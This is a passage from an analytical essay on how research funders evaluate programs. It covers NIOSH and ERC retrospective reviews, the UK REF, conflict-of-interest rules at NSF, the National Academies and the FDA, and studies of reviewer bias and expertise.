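The traumatic injury program received 4 for relevance and 4 for impact, according to EHS Today's *Report Evaluates NIOSH Injury Prevention Program*. The farming, forestry and fishing program also received 4 for relevance.

Each program's staff wrote an action plan in response to the committee's report. They presented it to NIOSH's senior managers and then to its Board of Scientific Counselors, an advisory body, which agreed to write a short assessment of every plan. This left a much better record than NSF managers kept of their response to COVs in 2001. NIOSH (2020) says that it spent several years carrying out the recommendations. It describes the reviews as an introduction to program evaluation and a chance to "receive validation from a prestigious group", which is one reason why agencies pay for them.

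A later panel reviewed the farming program's work from 2007 to 2012 and gave it 5 for relevance and 4 for impact, both higher than before, according to Safety+Health's *NIOSH program receives high ratings for relevance, impact*. Paul Gunderson, a former director of the National Farm Medicine Center, convened and chaired this panel, which was not an Academies committee. Because different people graded the program under a different arrangement, one extra point is weak evidence of progress, though the program may well have improved after acting on the earlier advice.

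NIOSH then ran its own reviews of five programs between 2017 and 2019, again with outside experts. Each panelist scored relevance and impact separately from one to five, and the chair averaged the scores. The panels looked for evidence that a program had contributed to an outcome, rather than proof that it had caused one. Every program scored at least 8 out of 10. If the total is the sum of the two scores, the range is 2 to 10, so all five programs were in the top quarter of the scale. The scores may be deserved, but they would give a director little help deciding which program to expand.

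The Academies no longer appoint the panels for these NIOSH reviews, but they continued to assess the NIST laboratories at least up to fiscal year 2025.

### One finished project at a time

The European Research Council (ERC) grades individual projects, which makes its results easier to count. From 2015 to 2022 it reviewed about 40 percent of the projects it had funded under the European Union's 2007–2013 research budget. *The ERC pioneering years* (2024) describes the method and results. ERC staff drew the projects at random within each grant type and field, leaving out only a few unusual cases, such as projects that had ended early. Random selection removes the main objection to NSF's nuggets, because a disappointing project had the same chance of being chosen as a successful one of the same grant type and field.

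The share of completed projects they sampled varied from year to year. They sampled 223 of 470 in the 2017 round (European Research Council, 2018) and 225 of 823 in 2020 (European Research Council, 2021).

The ERC organized 25 panels, one for each field in which it judges proposals, with three or four experts on each. Its governing body, the Scientific Council, chose the experts. Two or three members of each panel had usually served on ERC selection panels before. At least one had never done so, had never held an ERC grant and had not applied for one in the past five years. Nobody could grade a project they had helped select. Over the seven rounds, 471 panel members took part, some more than once, and the panels called in 434 outside specialists when they needed more expertise.

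Panel members began by reading the original plan, the final report and a citation analysis. The ERC told them to rely mainly on the content of the publications and to use the citation analysis only as support. Each member wrote individual reports on their assigned projects, and the panel then met for one or two days to agree on a grade and a joint report for every project. In 2020 a panel had an average of nine projects, which left roughly one to two hours to discuss each. A COV that had to review 26 programs in three days could give each program far less attention.

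The top grade was for a breakthrough, which the ERC defined as revolutionary work that had created a new paradigm, rapidly and profoundly changed an accepted one, or produced findings or tools that had "swept through a field". The lower grades were, in descending order, for a major advance, an incremental contribution and no appreciable contribution. The table gives the first six rounds and the total for all seven.

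| Grade | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthrough | 21.6% | 24.7% | 19.2% | 15.9% | 18.0% | 17.9% | 20% |
| Major advance | 49.8% | 47.9% | 59.7% | 59.0% | 61.9% | 63.5% | 58% |
| Incremental | 25.1% | 26.3% | 19.6% | 25.1% | 17.6% | 17.7% | 20% |
| No appreciable contribution | 3.5% | 1.1% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 0.9% | 2% |

The changes in the share of breakthroughs are about what chance would produce. In a random sample of 225 projects with a true rate of 20 percent, the result would usually fall between 15 and 25 percent. The combined share of the top two grades rose from 71 percent in 2015 to 81 percent in 2020, which is harder to explain by chance. Either the projects improved or the panels became more generous. Having panels in different years grade some of the same projects would help separate the two explanations.

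### Is one project in five a revolution?

The breakthrough rate looks too high for the definition. If the 2020 sample was representative, the 823 projects that ended between July 2017 and June 2018 included nearly 150 breakthroughs, or about six in each of the 25 fields, from one funder in one year. The panels were also judging only about two years after the projects ended. Some of the examples are impressive, such as Thijs Ettema's project, whose discovery of the Asgard archaea, a group of microbes, changed biologists' account of how complex cells arose. But it is hard to believe that so many projects had already transformed their fields. More likely, the panels gave the top grade to the best work they saw, whether or not it met the definition.

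A panel can see what a project produced more easily than at NIOSH, because an ERC grant has a named leader, a plan and publications that acknowledge the funding. However, the ERC's questionnaire had no question about what the researcher would have achieved without the grant. Svante Pääbo and Anne L'Huillier, who both received grants for established researchers in 2008, later won Nobel Prizes, but researchers of that standing could probably have found other money for at least some of the work.

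Some grantees did address the point in comments the ERC published with the results. Jean-Julien Aucouturier said the ERC let him move into cognitive neuroscience when he had little record in the field, while other funders tended to favor established applicants. Holger Puchta said his group was one of very few in Europe able to continue its kind of work on editing plant genes. Grantees have every reason to be grateful, but a panel could check these claims by looking at what other funders were supporting at the time.

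Waiting two years gave results some time to appear, and panels could count papers published after a project ended. They also forecast each project's wider effects. Nearly half of the projects had already had at least a moderate effect on the economy, policy or society, and panels expected more than 70 percent to have one eventually. The ERC could test these forecasts by having new panels review the same projects ten years later. Panels acknowledged that some projects they graded as incremental might look better with time, especially those that had collected large amounts of archaeological or astronomical data.

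### What the ERC concluded

The European Research Council concluded that its selection process had worked, and that Europe had more excellent research than it could fund. The number of projects rose from nearly 300 in 2007 to 900 in 2013, while the share of breakthroughs stayed roughly level. If the ERC had been running out of good proposals, that share should have fallen.

This argument is reasonable but not conclusive. If applications grew along with the budget, the ERC may have been just as selective as before, and a larger budget without more applicants could have a different effect. If panels gave the top grade to the best projects they reviewed, the share of projects with that grade would also stay level even if average quality changed. The ERC also chose the graders and published their verdict itself, and it would benefit from a larger budget.

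The claim about selection is weaker still, because the panels graded only projects that had won funding. To show that selection worked, the ERC would have to compare their results with those of rejected applicants. If 75 percent of the best rejected applicants had produced major advances with other money, the ERC's 78 percent would be little evidence of good judgment. COVs, by contrast, read the rejected proposals but no longer assess results as a standard part of their work.

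The ERC also reported that risky projects were more likely to produce breakthroughs. Panels classed 83 percent of the breakthroughs as high-risk and high-gain, compared with about 65 percent of all projects. With an overall breakthrough rate of 20 percent, this implies that about 26 percent of the high-risk, high-gain projects were breakthroughs, compared with about 10 percent of the others. But the same people judged both the risk and the result when they already knew how each project had turned out, and it is easy to see great potential in a project that has succeeded. The ERC could have tested the claim properly with the risk ratings that its selection panels gave before the work began.

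The finding that interdisciplinary projects do better has a similar problem. One of the two questions about interdisciplinarity was whether other fields had recognized or applied the research. Other fields are more likely to notice important work, so the answer partly measures success.

The explanations for poor results are more useful than these correlations. When a project received one of the two lower grades, the panel had to say why. Apart from general underperformance, the most common reason was too much ambition, such as a team too small for its plan or too little time to build an instrument. Other teams had pursued safer objectives than they had proposed. Some panelists thought the selection panels should have noticed a weak hypothesis at the start. A funder can address this by asking applicants to test the central assumption early and plan for its failure, as the panels recommended.

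### Grading departments in the UK

The REF also relies on panels of experts in each subject, but the UK's higher-education funding bodies use it to help decide how to divide money among universities. In the latest exercise, REF 2021, publications and other outputs counted for 60 percent of the result, impact outside academia for 25 percent and the research environment for 15 percent. Panels graded the work from one star, for research recognized nationally, to four stars, for research that was world-leading in originality, significance and rigor. Work below the one-star standard was unclassified.

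The overall results put 41 percent of the work at four stars, 43 percent at three, 14 percent at two and 2 percent at one. Departments had to submit an average of 2.5 outputs for each full-time researcher and naturally chose their strongest, so these figures don't show that 84 percent of all British research is internationally excellent or better. The grades measure the quality of a department's best work. That may be a fair basis for sharing out money, but it doesn't show how much of the department's research produced nothing of value.

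Departments submitted case studies to show impact. Each had to describe a particular benefit, identify the research behind it and give sources that a panel could check. The research could date back to 2000, but the benefit had to fall between August 2013 and the end of 2020. The long interval allows for slow results, and a department can wait for a later exercise if its research has produced no benefit yet. But a department may also get credit for work by people who left years ago.

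A case study shows that one piece of research contributed to one benefit, but not what the grant program that funded the research achieved, because the department may have drawn on several funders and has no reason to mention the projects that failed. A program reviewer could use the same format, with its checkable sources, but should choose the projects at random.

The funding bodies have scheduled the next exercise for 2029, a year later than they first planned. In September 2025 they paused preparations for three months to reconsider the design.

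### How much a high grade tells a funder

Grades are still useful for comparing projects within a program, even though they cluster at the top. With the ERC's overall share of projects at each grade, two projects chosen at random would receive different grades about 58 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent if panels used all four grades equally. The grades are much less informative about the program as a whole, because nobody knows how the same panels would have graded another funder's projects.

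The best remedy is to add a comparison group, made up of projects that the funder rejected but someone else paid for, or projects from a similar program, without telling the panel which are which. Hiding this would be difficult in a small field because the reviewers would recognize most of the work. They might still grade more honestly if they had to rank the projects instead of calling each one excellent.

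The results of a small program also depend heavily on chance. Suppose a program has 20 grants and is as good as the ERC average, with a one in five chance of a breakthrough on each. It would produce four breakthroughs on average, but anything from one to eight would be unsurprising. A funder that saw one breakthrough in its program and seven in a rival's could easily mistake chance for a difference in quality, even if every panelist had graded perfectly. With so few grants, the panel can examine all of them, and its written reasons for each grade will be more useful than the percentages.

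## What do conflict rules allow when nobody is free of ties?

NSF and the National Academies both list the ties that disqualify a panel member, and both allow exceptions. In a small field the exceptions matter as much as the lists, because applying the rules strictly could leave nobody to appoint.

### NSF's list

Members of a COV are special government employees, outsiders who work for an agency for a limited number of days, so federal ethics law applies to them. They watch a briefing on conflicts and sign a form before the meeting, according to NSF's *Information for panel, site visit or committee of visitor participants*. The January 2026 edition of the form lists which ties to a person or institution count as conflicts when that person or institution is involved in a proposal.

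| Tie | When it counts |
|---|---|
| Employer, including paid consulting or advisory work | Now or in the past 12 months |
| Institution that is considering hiring the member or has arranged to | Now |
| Institution that gave the member an honorarium or award | Past 12 months |
| Institution where the member is an officer, trustee, committee chair, student or member of a visiting committee | Now, with some exceptions |
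| Company in which the member owns shares | Now |
| Co-author or collaborator | Past 48 months |
| Co-editor of a journal or proceedings | Past 24 months |
| Doctoral adviser or doctoral student | Always |
| Close relative, close friend or business partner | Now |
| Anyone with whom the member seeks a financial relationship | Now |

Current jobs, prospective jobs and shares also count when they belong to the member's spouse, minor child, business partner or anyone in the household. The list applies to the whole panel, including the quarter of members who must have no recent application to the program.

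A member who comes across a listed name must stop work at once and contact the program officer, who decides what to do. NSF doesn't prescribe a remedy, so the officer could let the member continue, take the member off that file (a recusal), ask NSF's ethics officials for a waiver, or drop a member with too many conflicts from the panel. On a COV, the officer may work for the program under review.

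The rules have become firmer. The 2004 edition of the form, which NSF was still using for a COV in fiscal year 2007, listed most of the same ties as examples of what "may" be a conflict. The current edition treats them as conflicts and adds an entry on people with whom a member seeks a financial relationship. That entry could apply to many people in a small field, where a researcher may be hoping for a paid part in a grantee's next project.

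Recusal works well for single files. Suppose a COV has six members, each with a tie to 30 percent of the files. If the ties are independent, about 93 percent of the files will still have at least three members without a tie. But recusal can't help with questions about the program as a whole, such as whether it funded good work, because all six members have ties to some of the files being judged.

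### Waivers

A waiver is formal permission to serve despite a conflict. Federal employees, including special government employees, need one because a criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009), bars them from taking a substantial personal part in a particular matter in which they know they have a financial interest. Giving advice counts as taking part. The financial interests of a spouse, minor child, business partner, employer or prospective employer count as the person's own. A professor on a COV therefore has an interest in her university's grants, even if she has never met the people who hold them.

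Three exceptions are relevant to expert panels:

- **The interest is small.** The official who appoints the member decides in writing, in advance and after full disclosure, that the interest is not substantial enough to be likely to affect the member's integrity.
- **The interest is remote.** The Office of Government Ethics may exempt a whole class of interests by regulation if they are too remote or inconsequential to matter. It issued a final rule on exemptions and waivers in *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (1996).
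- **The panel needs the person.** For a member of a federal advisory committee, the appointing official reviews the member's financial disclosure report and certifies in writing that the need for the member's services outweighs the potential for a conflict.

Anyone can ask for a copy of an individual waiver, though the agency may withhold some details.

The third exception is the most useful in a small field because it allows a large interest if the expertise is scarce enough. The statute does not require the official to search for a substitute first, so someone chosen for convenience could be treated as necessary. The exception also applies only to committees under the Federal Advisory Committee Act. NSF still offers COV records under that Act, which suggests that COV members qualify, but this is worth checking now that most COVs have lost their parent committees.

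Section 208 covers only financial interests. Friendship and co-authorship fall under separate federal rules, which keep people off a matter if the public might question their impartiality.

### The National Academies' test

The Academies' legal duties date from 1997. That January, a federal appeals court ruled that the Federal Advisory Committee Act covered them, and the Academies protested that officials and lobbyists would compromise their independence. Congress responded in December with a separate section of the law (Goozner and Maudlin 2006, *Ensuring Independence and Objectivity at The National Academies*).

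The US Office of Research Integrity (ORI) reproduces the Academies' main duties. The Academies must make their best efforts to ensure that no committee member has a relevant conflict, unless they promptly disclose the conflict publicly and determine that it is unavoidable. They must also make their best efforts to ensure that the membership is fairly balanced and that the report reflects their independent judgment. The public must be able to see the members' names and comment on them. The Academies decide what counts as balanced or unavoidable.

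The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence* (2021) defines a conflict as a financial interest that the committee's work could affect "directly and predictably". The interest may belong to the member or to the member's spouse, domestic partner or dependent child. A member also has a conflict if such an interest belongs to an organization that currently employs the member, pays the member for advice, uses the member as an expert witness, has the member as an officer or trustee, or funds the member's research. The Academies ignore assets worth less than $15,000, diversified funds, and research money awarded on merit with no restrictions on how the recipient does or publishes the work.

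Under the exemption for merit-based research money, an ordinary grant from the program under review does not by itself give a scientist a conflict. According to Goozner and Maudlin, the Academies' 2003 policy treated a financial relationship with the program under review as a conflict, but the 2021 policy has no such clause.

The Academies may appoint someone with a conflict only if they have been unable to identify another person who:

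1. has the specific expertise and experience required;
2. is available to serve; and
3. does not also have a conflict.

They then call the conflict unavoidable and disclose it on their website when they form the committee, and again in the report. All members must also disclose relevant relationships from the past five years and any publications from that period that take a position on an issue central to the committee's work.

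### Twelve people, all with ties

Suppose the Academies are reviewing a research program in a field with 12 qualified people, and they need one of the 12 to judge the program's use of a difficult laboratory method. The review could directly and predictably affect the income of some small institutes and of a company that sells the method. The table shows how the two sets of rules would treat the 12.

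| People | Tie | Files closed to them under NSF's list | Conflict under the Academies' policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Work for institutes that live mostly on the program's grants | Their institute's | Yes |
| 2 | Paid advisers to the company | The company's | Yes |
| 1 | Owns $40,000 of the company's shares | The company's | Yes |
| 3 | University professors with unrestricted merit-based grants from the program | Their university's | Not because of the grant |
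| 2 | Wrote papers with grantees last year | Their co-authors' | No |
| 1 | Has argued for ten years that the program's approach is mistaken | None | No |

The Academies would start by identifying the conflicts. Six of the 12 candidates clearly have one. The three professors are harder to classify, because employment by an affected organization counts and their universities could lose grants. If the universities are large and the grants small, the Academies could reasonably decide that the professors have no conflict. That would leave six candidates without a conflict, although all 12 have ties.

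Suppose only four of the 12 have enough expertise in the method: one institute researcher, one adviser to the company, one professor and the critic. The Academies invite the professor, who is too busy. The critic is available and has no financial stake, so the critic meets all three conditions. That makes the conflicts of the institute researcher and the company adviser avoidable, so the Academies can't appoint either of them.

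The place therefore goes to a critic, the person with the strongest reason to want the program to look bad, provided that he or she is open to changing their mind. The Academies may need to balance the critic with someone who holds a contrasting view. But the remaining supporters who know the method have conflicts of interest, so that person will probably know it less well.

If the critic also declined, only the institute researcher and the company adviser would be left. Either conflict would then be unavoidable, and the Academies could appoint one of them with the required disclosures. The test doesn't determine which one, though the obvious choice would be the person with less at stake.

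Whether an exception is justified depends heavily on how the Academies describe the expertise they need. An exception may be the only way to fill the place if they insist on years of hands-on experience with the method. If they ask for someone who can read its results, the co-authors may qualify, in which case there is no case for an exception. To check a claim that a conflict was unavoidable, outsiders should ask for that description as well as the disclosure.

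### Rivals and believers

In the example, owning shares disqualifies a person, but ten years of public opposition does not. The Academies' policy lets people with strong views, or close links to a group with a strong position, serve unless they are unwilling to learn anything new about the issue. NSF's list still leaves decisions about rivals to the program officer. The officer might exclude a rival under the general clause on personal relationships that cast doubt on a member's impartiality, but the form's example of such a relationship is a close friendship.

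These priorities are reasonable because staff can check whether someone owns shares more easily than whether they have an open mind, and a rule against firm opinions would exclude many of the people who know the subject best. But the priorities suit drug regulation better than basic research, where careers often depend more on whether a theory succeeds than on shares. A scientist who has spent 15 years on an approach has more to lose from a bad verdict than someone with $16,000 in a company's stock.

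Balancing opposing views on a committee solves only part of the problem. A committed supporter and a committed opponent may cancel each other out in a vote, but the committee still needs members who can weigh their arguments. If a field has split into two camps, those members have to come from outside it. The law also doesn't specify how to measure balance.

The two sets of rules differ on friends and collaborators. NSF bars a recent co-author of a grantee from that grantee's file. The Academies don't count co-authorship with a grantee as a financial conflict or require members to disclose it routinely, although a general clause covers other information likely to affect public confidence in the committee.

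### How strict should the definition be?

The Academies have revised their policy several times, and critics have usually objected that it covers too few ties. Goozner and Maudlin, writing for the Center for Science in the Public Interest, a health advocacy group, examined 21 Academies committees, mostly on health and environmental regulation, with 320 members in total. At least 56 members, or 18 percent, had had a financial tie in the previous five years to a company or industry with a stake in their committee's topic. The Academies had publicly disclosed fewer than half of the relevant ties. Goozner and Maudlin also counted 66 members with pro-industry positions, compared with nine who worked for or were closely identified with environmental or public-interest groups.

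CSPI did not choose the committees at random, so the 18 percent is not an estimate for the Academies as a whole. The Academies objected that the definition included ties that had ended. Their spokesman, Bill Kearney, said they considered only current financial interests (Schmidt 2006, *Research Issues*). The Academies also argued that CSPI's rule would make it nearly impossible to recruit qualified experts. That is hard to accept as a general claim, because about four in five members had no known tie of the kind CSPI wanted to ban, but it could still be true of particular specialties.

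Goozner acknowledged to Schmidt that the investigation had found no evidence that industry ties had altered any committee's conclusions. He asked whether the ties might make committees less bold. That would be hard to detect, because there is no report by a different committee to compare with.

Goozner and Maudlin make a stronger case for checking members' ties. The Academies relied on members to disclose their own ties, saying that they appointed too many people each year to investigate each one. In 2003 and 2004, advocacy groups and two senators protested about a panel on perchlorate, a chemical in rocket fuel. The Academies had said that one member no longer worked for the industry, but he turned out to have helped write a new report for perchlorate users claiming that trace amounts were harmless. The Academies forced him to resign. In a small field, colleagues would probably already know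 about such a tie, so asking for public comments on proposed members is an easy safeguard.

According to Taylor's *National Academies Revise Conflict of Interest Policy*, the Academies began printing conflict disclosures in their reports in 2017, instead of only online. They were also considering whether past ties should count as conflicts. Under the 2021 policy, members must disclose past ties but may still serve.

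The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, called this inadequate. Its main example was a 14-member committee that reported in February 2021 on drug companies selling medicines in vials larger than patients need. The committee advised Congress not to make the companies repay the cost of the wasted drugs. The Academies had disclosed unavoidable conflicts for two members. POGO found that at least seven others had current or past ties to drug companies that the report did not mention. One of them was working as an expert witness for Merck at $875 an hour while he served on the committee.

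That report came out before the new policy took effect in September 2021. Under the policy, current work as an expert witness for an affected company is a conflict, and the report would have to list financial ties to such companies from the past five years. POGO objected that a member could still own stock in any number of drug companies, as long as each holding was under $15,000, and that the exemption for merit-based research money could cover a doctor who depends on a company's grants. POGO wanted to disqualify anyone with a relevant tie in the past ten years, unless the Academies publicly justified an exception.

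In the field of 12, POGO's rule would disqualify the three professors and perhaps others. The Academies would have to appoint more people as exceptions and publish an explanation for each. In a small field, the main benefit of a strict definition may be that it can stop a funder from treating a heavily tied panel as normal, even though it cannot create untied experts.

### Can a large field supply untied experts?

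The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a useful test case because it draws on large medical specialties and keeps records of its conflict-of-interest waivers. Its advisory committees recommend whether to approve drugs, and many of the best-known experts also consult for drug companies. The FDA has granted both full waivers and limited waivers, which let a member join the discussion but not vote.

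*Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees* (Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta, 2007), a study done under contract to the FDA, covered 124 standing members at 16 meetings, 32 of whom had waivers. It combined years of experience, years of clinical practice, publications and citations into an index of expertise. Members with waivers averaged 0.40 on the index and the others 0.31. That difference equals about 14 more years of experience or 260 more publications, with the other measures unchanged. Expertise did not rise with the dollar value of the conflict.

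The measure is crude because it measures general eminence, and someone with fewer publications may know more about the drug in question. Still, one would expect this result if companies and regulators want the same people.

Ackerley and colleagues then looked for people to replace 17 members at the four meetings with the most waivers. In about 88 hours they found 70 candidates, nearly all with an index at least as high as the average for members with waivers or as that of the person they would replace. The FDA searched the candidates' publications for statements about financial interests. Thirty-two candidates had disclosed direct ties to drug companies, 30 had stated that they had no conflicts, five had indirect ties, and three had given no information. Judging by these statements, there were enough substitutes in every specialty except pharmacology, which needed two and had one.

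But when the FDA ran the same search on the 17 members whose conflicts it already knew about, it found disclosures of direct ties for only 11, and three of the 17 had declared no conflicts in print. If the search missed the same share of conflicts among the 70 candidates, about 49 of them had conflicts, rather than just the 32 who disclosed direct ties, and about 20 were free. That would be barely enough for 17 places even if everyone agreed to serve, and the study did not cover their willingness to serve. The estimate is rough because it rests on 17 people, and some of the mismatches came from broader legal definitions or later investments rather than concealment.

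The study concluded that committees without conflicts were a speculative possibility and would cost much more to recruit. *FDA Can Find Unconflicted Advisory Committee Members, Groups Say* (FDAnews, 2007) reports that several public-interest groups, including CSPI, looked at the same data and told the FDA it could easily find qualified people without conflicts. "Easily" is an overstatement, but the study probably made the task look harder than it was, because the search was mainly for people as eminent as the average member with a waiver. Members without waivers already held about three-quarters of the places, and a lower standard would have produced more candidates.

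Other evidence suggests that many committees could manage with few conflicts. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie, Almeida and colleagues, 2006) examined 221 FDA drug committee meetings from 2001 to 2004. At 73 percent of the meetings, at least one member or voting consultant had declared a conflict, and only 1 percent of members' appearances led to a recusal. But on 7 of the 16 committees, at most 20 percent of participants had conflicts. Lurie and colleagues credit such low rates to effort. The specialty may matter just as much, since rates ranged from 10 percent on the committee for reproductive health drugs to 51 percent on the one for anesthetics.

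### Would removing them have changed the votes?

Lurie and colleagues also recounted the votes at 76 meetings about specific drugs, leaving out members with conflicts, and the majority verdict did not change at any of them. The FDA's supporters found this reassuring. Lurie told the Los Angeles Times (*Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*) that an unchanged outcome did not by itself make conflicts acceptable.

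The result is weaker than it looks, because at most 43 of the 76 meetings had a voter with a conflict to remove. With so few meetings, finding no changed verdicts is compatible with a true rate of about 7 percent. Removing those voters made the margin less favorable to the drug in 31 of the 43 meetings and more favorable in eight. Some of this apparent bias is arithmetic, because removing anyone from a unanimous vote for a drug shrinks the margin.

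A counterexample comes from 2005, outside the study's dates, when a committee considered the risks of three painkillers. Members who had received consulting fees from the makers cast 93 percent of their votes in favor of the drugs, compared with 56 percent for members without conflicts. Without the members with conflicts, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market.

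Individual members with any conflict were about 10 percent more likely than their colleagues to vote for the drug. Surprisingly, the clearest effect came from ties to a competitor of the drug's maker, which raised the likelihood by about 20 percent. The result for ties to the maker itself was inconclusive because only 11 meetings were usable.

The FDA argued that someone with a stake in a competitor should want the drug to fail, so these members were voting against their own interests. Another study for the FDA, *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009), extended the data to early 2008 and to medical devices and biological products. It found no evidence that having a financial interest made members more likely to vote in its favor.

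Lurie and colleagues had suggested another explanation, that a tie to any company may signal sympathy with the industry. If so, looking only for votes that benefit a particular company would miss the bias. In a small research field, rivals have financial reasons to spare the program as a whole, and shared assumptions could likewise add to those reasons.

Later studies reached different conclusions. Cooper and Golec compared committee decisions with objective criteria and found that committees with conflicted members did better, according to Policy and Medicine's *Report Finds “Conflicts of Interest” Have No Effect on FDA Advisory Committee* (2015). They argued that strict rules keep highly qualified people away. But *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) drew on the votes and financial interests of 1,379 members. Its main finding, as quoted by RAPS,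 a society for regulatory professionals, was that members whose only financial relationship was with the drug's maker tended to vote for the drug, while members with ties to several companies did not.

This distinction between one tie and several could be useful to a funder with no untied reviewers. Conflict rules generally depend on whether a tie exists, and sometimes on how much it is worth, but not on whether the reviewer has other sources of support. A researcher with grants from four funders can risk offending one of them, but few reviewers will be in that position in a field with a single main funder.

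## Does a reviewer's closeness to the work change the verdict?

The drug advisers' ties were mostly to companies. In research, a reviewer is more likely to work on the same subject as the people under review, or to have written papers with them or supervised them. Reviewers favor people they have worked with, even over better candidates. But they judge work on their own subject with more knowledge than outsiders do and, when names are hidden, mark it more harshly.

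In all research on this question, a high score from a close reviewer is ambiguous. The reviewer may be doing a friend a favor, or may have seen a strength that others missed. Researchers can't tell which from the scores alone, so they also need a separate measure of how good the work was.

### Favor and knowledge at the National Institutes of Health

The most thorough attempt to separate reviewers' expertise from their bias is Li (2017), *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, a study of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. It found that reviewers were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area, and that the benefits of their expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from their bias. An earlier draft, Li (2013), *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, sets out the method and gives results for 93,558 grant applications.

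Li counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. But good scientists get cited more, so better scores for cited applicants could reflect quality rather than favor. To separate the two, Li used the difference between permanent and temporary members of NIH committees. Permanent members serve for four years and typically give the first assessment of eight to ten applications at a meeting, while temporary members do one or two. The two groups have similar publication records, and many people serve in both roles at different times. Li therefore compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. If applicants cited by more permanent members do better, the likely reason is those members' greater influence.

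Li also needed to know how good the rejected projects were. Applicants for these large grants have often nearly finished the research when they apply, so they tend to publish it whether or not they win. Li matched application titles to papers that the same applicants published soon after the review, before the grant could have funded them, and counted the papers' citations.

In Li's draft, each additional permanent member who had cited an applicant raised the chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of about 21 percent. Li attributed about 0.5 points of this to bias, which helped an applicant as much as a quarter of a standard deviation increase in quality would have. But the committees also judged the quality of these applicants more accurately. An extra 100 future citations raised the chance of funding by 1.09 points for applicants whom a permanent member had cited, compared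 with 0.67 points for the others.

Li then estimated what would have happened if the committees had treated close applicants like everyone else. About 2.7 percent of applications would have had a different outcome, and the funded projects would have produced 2 to 3 percent fewer papers and citations. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) puts the loss in average quality at around 3 percent for the published version of the study.

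This net effect is small, much smaller than the differences between committees. In the bottom quarter to third of committees, a better application was less likely to win funding, which is a bigger problem for a funder than the members' closeness to the applicants.

Li's result is not good support for filling a panel with insiders, for two reasons. First, NIH already excludes an applicant's coauthors, advisers and colleagues from the discussion and the vote, so the study covers reviewers who know the work but mostly have no strong tie to the applicant. Second, Li measures quality by citations, and in a small field the people who cite a project are largely the people who could have reviewed it. If they share a mistaken enthusiasm for it, they will raise both its score and its citations, and the citations will seem to confirm the score.

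### Ties between people

Spain used to choose the committees for academic promotions partly by lot, which gave researchers a natural experiment. A candidate whose coauthor happened to be drawn should be no better, on average, than a similar candidate whose coauthor was not. In a September draft of their study, Zinovyeva and Bagues (2012) found that having a coauthor or doctoral adviser on the committee helped a candidate as much as one more standard deviation of research output would. A weaker link, such as an evaluator having sat on the candidate's thesis committee, had about a quarter of that effect.

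According to Zinovyeva and Bagues' October 2012 draft, candidates promoted through a weak link to an evaluator were later more productive than others who were promoted, while those with a strong link had worse research records. In the published version, *The Role of Connections in Academic Promotions* (2015), Zinovyeva and Bagues concluded that bias outweighs any gain in information when the evaluator is the candidate's adviser, colleague or coauthor, but that weaker links may improve the choice.

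Connections do not always have this effect. *Promotion through Connections* (2017) contrasts the Spanish result with research on leading economics and finance journals, where papers by authors connected to the editors tend to receive more citations than other papers. These editors seem to use their connections to find good work. Both studies compare people who succeeded, so they show whether favoritism or better knowledge of the candidates had the larger effect, but not the size of either. A committee could strongly favor its friends and still look unbiased because it also knew which of them were good.

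The Spanish findings support NSF's decision to keep recent coauthors and doctoral advisers away from a grantee's files, and count against the National Academies' policy, which does not treat coauthorship as a conflict. They also suggest that a rule excluding everyone who has ever met the grantees would remove some useful reviewers.

But recusal may not be enough. Wennerås and Wold (1997), in *Nepotism and sexism in peer-review*, studied 114 applications for postdoctoral fellowships from the Swedish Medical Research Council. Applicants with a link to a committee member received higher scores than their publications could explain, even though that member did not score them. The other members seem to have been generous on their colleague's behalf. Sandström and Hällsten (2008), in *Persistent nepotism in peer-review*, found that in later applications for Swedish medical grants, applicants with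 a link to a reviewer still received a bonus of about 15 percent. In both studies the applicants with links may have been better in ways their publication records didn't show. But if reviewers do favor applicants linked to their colleagues, a panel should worry about ties between its members as well as ties to the grantees.

Reviewers suggested by the applicant gave higher scores than other reviewers at the Swiss National Science Foundation. *Gender and other potential biases in peer review* (Severin, Martins and colleagues, 2020) analyzed 38,250 reports on 12,294 grant applications from 2009 to 2016. On a scale from 1 to 6, reviewers suggested by the applicant gave an average of 5.12 and the rest 4.43. After adjusting for the field and for characteristics of the applicant and reviewer, the gap was 0.49 points, or about 0.4 of a standard deviation.

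The foundation used a reviewer suggested by an applicant only if the person had the right expertise, had not published with the applicant in the past five years, did not work at the same institution and had not applied in the same round. These checks evidently still let applicants pick sympathetic reviewers. Some of the gap in scores may instead reflect better understanding of the work, which Severin and colleagues could not rule out because they had no separate measure of quality. They also did not study whether the higher scores changed any funding decisions. The foundation has since stopped letting applicants nominate reviewers. A program under retrospective review would create the same problem by suggesting its own panel members.

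Reviewers from outside Switzerland also gave higher scores, by 0.47 points after adjustment. This is not the pattern we would expect if Swiss reviewers were protecting their colleagues. The Swiss reviewers may have been competing for the same budget as the applicants, or they may have had stricter habits. The result is a reason not to assume that foreign reviewers are neutral judges whose scores a funder can use to check those of local reviewers.

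### Favor toward finished work

In *The Social Structure of Consensus in Scientific Review*, Teplitskiy, Acuna and colleagues (2018) studied judgments of completed research, which are nearer to retrospective review. They used reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to PLOS ONE, a journal that asks reviewers only whether the science is sound. They measured closeness in steps through the coauthor network, where an author's coauthor is one step away and a coauthor's coauthor is two. Reviewers scored manuscripts about 0.11 points higher, on a scale from 1 to 4, for each step closer they were to the author.

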